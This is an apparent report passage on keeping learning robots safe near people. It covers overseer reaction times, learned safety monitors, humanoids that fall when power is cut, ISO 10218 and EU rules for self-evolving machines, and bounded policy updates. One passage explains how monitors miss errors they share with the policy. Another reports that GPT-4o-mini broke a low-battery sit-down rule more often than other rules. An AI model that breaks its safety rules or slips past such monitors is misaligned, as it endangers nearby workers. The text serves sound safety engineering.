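The slow overseer and the fast filter can work together if the overseer acts before the motion begins. When the bracket arm picks up an object, a language model or a person has several seconds to identify it and choose a setting for the filter. For a part with an exposed corner, that setting could limit the 4-kilogram arm to 0.10 metres per second near a hand it could trap. For a full cup, it could limit tilt and acceleration, and for an unknown object the filter could use the strictest limits. This doesn't help if the object changes on the way, such as when a knife turns in the gripper.

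#### Monitors that share the policy's blind spots

A learned monitor can react faster than a language model and detect patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) trained one to correct or replace a fixed policy's actions in simulations that involved no people. On one robot-arm task, 70% of attempts had a collision without the monitor, and none of 100 did with it. In two mazes, the collision rate fell only from 58.7% to 29.0% and from 65.3% to 41.3%.

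A monitor protects people best when it makes different mistakes from the policy. If the policy makes a dangerous error in 1% of handovers and the monitor misses 10% of those errors, one handover in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If the monitor misses 80% because it fails on the same inputs as the policy, the figure rises to eight in 1,000. Shared mistakes are a particular concern for detectors such as SAFE, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes as predicting failures from the policy's own internal representations. If those represent a grey glove and a metal bracket in the same way, the detector can't tell them apart.

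| Overseer | Typical response | Main strength | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric filter | Milliseconds | Distance, speed and energy | Heat, blades and hands hidden from its sensors |
| Person | 0.5 to 1.4 s when alert | Context | Rare events, especially late in a shift |
| Cloud language model | About 4 to 6 s in Bajrami and colleagues' tests | Context, if it has time | Anything that changes while it is computing |
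| Learned monitor | Can run at every control step | Patterns without a written rule | Situations unlike its training data, including those that confuse the policy |

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

An arm bolted to a bench can simply halt, but a two-legged robot needs power and a working controller to stay upright, so a stop button that cuts its power makes it fall.

A falling humanoid far exceeds the contact limits discussed earlier. A 60-kilogram, 1.7-metre robot that topples like a rigid rod releases about 500 joules, roughly 1,000 times the limit for blunt contact with a hand, and its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. From a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds, which is shorter than the slow reaction time in the Japanese experiment. A real robot's legs would fold and absorb some of the energy, but not nearly enough to make the fall harmless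 to someone underneath.

The overseer therefore has to command a controlled movement, such as sitting down, instead of cutting power. If sitting takes 2 seconds and someone approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to start sitting when the person is about 4.9 metres away to finish before they are close enough for it to fall on them. The movement also relies on the same motors, battery and software that may have caused the emergency. Bajrami and colleagues' rules require their humanoid to sit down when its battery falls below 15%, while it still has the power to do so. GPT-4o-mini broke that rule more often than any other rule in the full-memory tests.

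ISO 25785-1, a standard still in preparation, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it at stage 30.20, meaning a committee was reviewing the draft. Work on a European version, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, began in January 2026. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. ISO plans a second part on how companies should integrate the robots into their workplaces.

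In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged humanoid designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports the company's claims that the robot detects people nearby, stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, and signals with lights and sounds before it moves. These are the right functions for a robot that can't simply switch off, but the article gives no test results for detection distance, sitting time or falls. It also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

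Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customer sites. Earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers, so most of those hours presumably show how reliably the robot does its job rather than how safely it behaves when someone walks up to it.

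## Certifying a robot whose behaviour keeps changing

Integrators, the companies that set up robots for particular jobs, test the finished installation before people work beside it. A robot that learns on the job keeps changing its behaviour after those tests. The usual solution is to certify limits that the robot's policy can't alter and let it change within them. This works well against hard impacts but can miss hazards that nobody listed beforehand.

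### How approval works

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for integrators. A factory that sets up its own robot takes on the integrator's duties. The second part (ISO, 2025) counts the workpieces and the task program as part of a robot application, so having the same arm handle a different kind of bracket changes the application.

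Approval starts with a hazard analysis. The integrator lists the tasks people do around the robot, then judges how each could hurt someone, and how severe and how likely the injury would be. The 2025 edition lists 22 kinds of task, up from 10 in 2011, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The additions include software integration and changes to the application. For the bracket arm, the analysis would also cover refilling the box and freeing a jammed part.

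The integrator then removes hazards where possible, for example by rounding a sharp edge, and controls the rest with safety functions. A safety function is a protective action with a required reliability, such as stopping the arm when someone comes too close. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives performance level d as the default for a protective stop, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The default for an emergency stop is level c, which means fewer than three. An integrator can choose a different level but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

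If people may touch the moving arm, the integrator also measures the force and pressure of contact and compares them with the body limits. The instruction handbook records those limits, the contact areas and the effective masses. When the factory changes the gripper, the speed or the part, the integrator revisits the hazard analysis and repeats the tests that the change affects.

All of this assumes that the robot will move tomorrow as it moved during the tests, which an online learner may not do.

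### What the 2025 revision covers

The revision moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into the main standard, which now has detailed requirements for hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting. It also sets reliability levels for individual safety functions, where the old edition generally required level d. Robots in the new Class I need only level b or its equivalent. Their moving arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. These limits apply only to the robot and not to what it holds, so a Class I arm could still push the corner of a bracket into someone's hand.

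Another new requirement, especially useful for learning robots, is that safety settings have a checksum, a short code that software computes from the settings. If anyone changes a speed limit, the code changes too, so an inspector can quickly confirm that the limits are still the ones the integrator tested.

The revision appears to have no rules for robots that learn. Machine learning isn't listed in Part 2's table of contents or among the main changes in its foreword, and Hartmann and colleagues describe no such rules in their comparison of the editions.

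Part 2 also applies only where the people near the robot are working adults and the public has restricted access or none. It excludes household products, healthcare, machines that lift people, and service robots that the public can reach. A research laboratory can count as an industrial environment. A shop open to customers can't, so an integrator who wanted to move the bracket arm to a shop counter would need another basis for approval, even if the policy and limits stayed the same.

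### Fixed limits around a changing policy

Certifying the policy itself to level d by testing is impractical. By the 3/n rule used earlier, showing fewer than one dangerous error per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without one. A fleet of 96 robots running day and night would need about three and a half years, and the policy could not be updated in that time. Engineers calculate the reliability of conventional safety functions from the known failure rates of components and from how the system detects faults, but no comparable failure rates exist for a neural network's decisions.

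The usual solution therefore certifies the limits around the policy:

1. The integrator defines the task, the space, the objects the robot may hold and the people who may be nearby.
2. The integrator works out the worst motion that any policy could command there, then sets limits on speed, force and space that make even this motion acceptable.
3. A separate safety controller enforces the limits. The policy can only send it requests, and the learning software has no permission to change its settings.
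4. The integrator tests the limits by commanding the worst motions deliberately, such as driving the arm into a measuring device at full permitted speed in its heaviest posture. A trained policy might never do this during a test.
5. The controller stores a checksum of its settings and refuses to start if the settings no longer match.
6. The policy may then change freely, as long as the assumptions in the first step still hold.

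The safety filters described earlier could do the third step, but only if they don't run as ordinary programs on the same computer as the policy, because a single crash or overload there could disable both the policy and the filters, or leave the last dangerous command running.

#### New hazards inside unchanged limits

Suppose an integrator approves the bracket arm for 0.25 metres per second, with a force limit at the gripper and a boundary around the bench. The contact tests used the flat side of a bracket.

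The policy then learns a faster grasp that leaves a corner sticking out. At 0.25 metres per second, a 4-kilogram arm carries about six times the energy limit for a corner that traps a hand, yet the robot is still within all its approved limits.

A robot can also become unsafe without learning anything, because the parts it handles can change. If a supplier starts making brackets from thinner sheet, their edges may be sharper, and the robot's existing policy and limits may no longer be safe together.

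The policy could also learn to save time by passing low over the rim of the bracket box. That path stays inside the boundary, but the robot can now trap a hand resting on the rim, where nobody measured the force.

Additional limits can prevent each of these. A shaped gripper could hold brackets only with their corners inward, and a forbidden zone could keep the arm well above the rim. The integrator could also assume that every part is sharp and limit the arm to 0.10 metres per second near a hand. The last 20 centimetres of a handover would then take 2 seconds instead of 0.8, which seems acceptable if the arm handles many different parts. But someone has to think of a hazard before setting a limit for it, and an exploring robot tends to find motions that nobody thought of.

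### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike ISO 10218, it has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", although its list of definitions omits the term. It also covers machines for consumers. It doesn't apply to machines built specially for research and temporary laboratory use, which probably exempts many robot-learning experiments.

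The rules fit the fixed-limits approach closely. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine.

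How the manufacturer defines the "task" could matter more than the movement space. If it defines the bracket arm's task as handing over brackets with their corners covered, a corner-first grasp breaks the rule even at a permitted speed, but it probably doesn't if the task is just "handing over brackets".

Under the Regulation, designers should also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This is an argument against any safety plan in which an operator watches a robot that rarely fails for a whole shift.

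Manufacturers of self-evolving machines must enable software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions, and must keep that data for a year. Each version of the safety software must stay in a log for five years after it is uploaded. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its installed software, but these requirements don't clearly oblige anyone to keep a copy of every task policy. After an injury, an investigator might therefore know exactly which safety filter was running but be unable to rerun the policy that proposed the motion.

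#### Third-party assessment

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. Two of them concern self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. On a plain reading, these two cover a camera system that stops the arm when it detects a hand and continues learning to detect hands, but not a learned handover policy that operates within conventional speed and force limits. A detector that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes is harder to classify without a definition of "self-evolving". Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep machine learning out of the safety functions, which is also sound engineering.

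#### When an update counts as a new machine

The Regulation treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The remedy must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A corner-first grasp creates a hazard, but if a lower speed setting is enough to fix it, the grasp may not count as a substantial modification.

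Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a substantially modified high-risk system is legally a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains. The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the European Commission hasn't said whether unpredictable drift within known bounds counts as "foreseen". The Machinery Regulation also uses the words "foreseen or planned", so online learning raises the same doubt there.

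#### The 2026 amendment

A robot with AI in a safety function could have fallen fully under both the European Union's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation, so the EU changed how the two laws apply in July 2026. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will now apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has to add them by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amending text. Manufacturers should in principle need only one conformity assessment, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), though the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The existing rules on self-evolving behaviour still apply from January 2027.

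The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 became a harmonised European standard on 7 September 2026, but under the outgoing Directive. Manufacturers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. It appears to have no rules on learning, so following it is unlikely to be enough for a self-evolving robot.

### How the United States differs

American law has no general equivalent of this pre-sale assessment. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, although its rules on guarding and lockout apply to them. Much of what those rules don't cover falls under the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

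Consensus standards supply the details. They are voluntary, but an inspector can use one as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. The American version of ISO 10218 is R15.06. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* describes work to align R15.06 and its Canadian counterpart with the 2025 edition.

An American employer could therefore let a supplier update the bracket arm every night without asking a regulator. The employer would still be responsible if an update created a recognised hazard, and might not know that anything had changed. A purchase contract that requires notice of every update would help. The general duty clause protects employees, so a customer hurt by a robot in a shop would have to rely on other law, such as product liability.

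### Freezing the policy or allowing bounded updates

Integrators and regulators have practical reasons to freeze a robot's policy before use. People then work beside the same version that was tested, and investigators can rerun it after an accident. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that both of the AI Act's assessment routes assume a test at one point in time. Repeated approval also costs money, and Hartmann and colleagues already expect the new measurement and documentation duties to raise engineering costs. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) finds that researchers consistently treat safety as a condition for industrial use, and that some call for adaptive robots to be tested and certified before such use.

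One reason to allow updates is that freezing a policy doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, list worn hardware, drifting sensors, new objects and changing users among the reasons a policy gets worse after deployment. Freezing also preserves known faults. If the bracket arm regularly brushes the wrists of left-handed workers, it isn't cautious to leave it unchanged for a year.

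An update can also make a robot lose a safety-critical skill, and Nguyen and colleagues find that existing systems don't explicitly prevent this. For example, an arm that learns to serve left-handed workers might stop slowing down for right-handed ones.

It seems better to freeze the safety functions and allow policy updates where the fixed limits protect people from the worst motion the robot could make, including with the objects it actually holds. If those limits protect people only when the policy holds a blade the right way round, the policy is part of the safety function and should stay frozen until someone has tested the new version.

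A robot that learns on the job can meet such a rule by learning in batches. Nguyen and colleagues separate a fast loop, in which the robot acts with a fixed policy, from a slow loop that generates updates and checks them before use. The bracket arm could collect experience during the day, train a candidate policy overnight and start the next shift with it only if it passed the checks. The arm could not improve within a shift, but workers would know when to expect a change.

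### What could justify an update

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose certifying a region of acceptable behaviour instead of a single version. Their measure of change is

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

where S(t) is the robot's current state, B the certified region and d the distance between them. Δ is zero while the robot stays inside the region. For robots that keep learning, they suggest comparing each change with a range approved beforehand, much as American regulators let makers of medical devices plan certain changes in advance.

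They acknowledge that nobody can measure Δ as a single number, so a company has to choose observable substitutes. For the bracket arm, these could include speed, contact force, distance from the bench and how often the filter intervenes. None of these would detect the corner-first grasp, so the company would also have to record which way the bracket points.

Comparing each version with the certified region, not just with the previous version, prevents small changes from adding up. Suppose the arm starts with a 20-centimetre gap above the box rim, and each nightly update shrinks the gap by 2%. The first update removes only 4 millimetres, but after 30 updates the gap is 10.9 centimetres, less than the 12-centimetre minimum that ISO 13854 sets to avoid crushing an arm.

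The amount of retesting can then depend on what changed:

| Change | Evidence before use |
|---|---|
| New motion within the tested postures, objects and contact points | Policy version, matching checksum, and a replay of past situations with no new violations |
| New path close to a fixed surface | Check for clamping, with contact measurements at any new point |
| New grasp, tool or part | Check of exposed edges, weight and effective mass, with new pressure measurements if needed |
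| New room, task or group of workers | New hazard analysis, even if the policy is the same |
| Change to a limit, safety filter or person detector | Renewed validation of the safety function, and outside assessment where the law requires it |

Retesting one contact point can be practical even when repeating every measurement is not. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that testing three contact points for two body parts takes 5.2 hours, which is about 52 minutes per combination. A company could fit one or two of these tests between shifts.

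The replay should include every dangerous motion the robot has made. Eide and Holt would make each confirmed failure a compulsory test for later versions, while a breach of a force limit would trigger a safe stop immediately. A replay can't show how a worker would react to the new motion, so the robot should run at reduced speed during the first shift with a new version.

The company should also keep the last approved version ready to restore. It should tell workers before restoring it, because those who have grown used to the new motion may reach for brackets in the wrong place when the old one returns.
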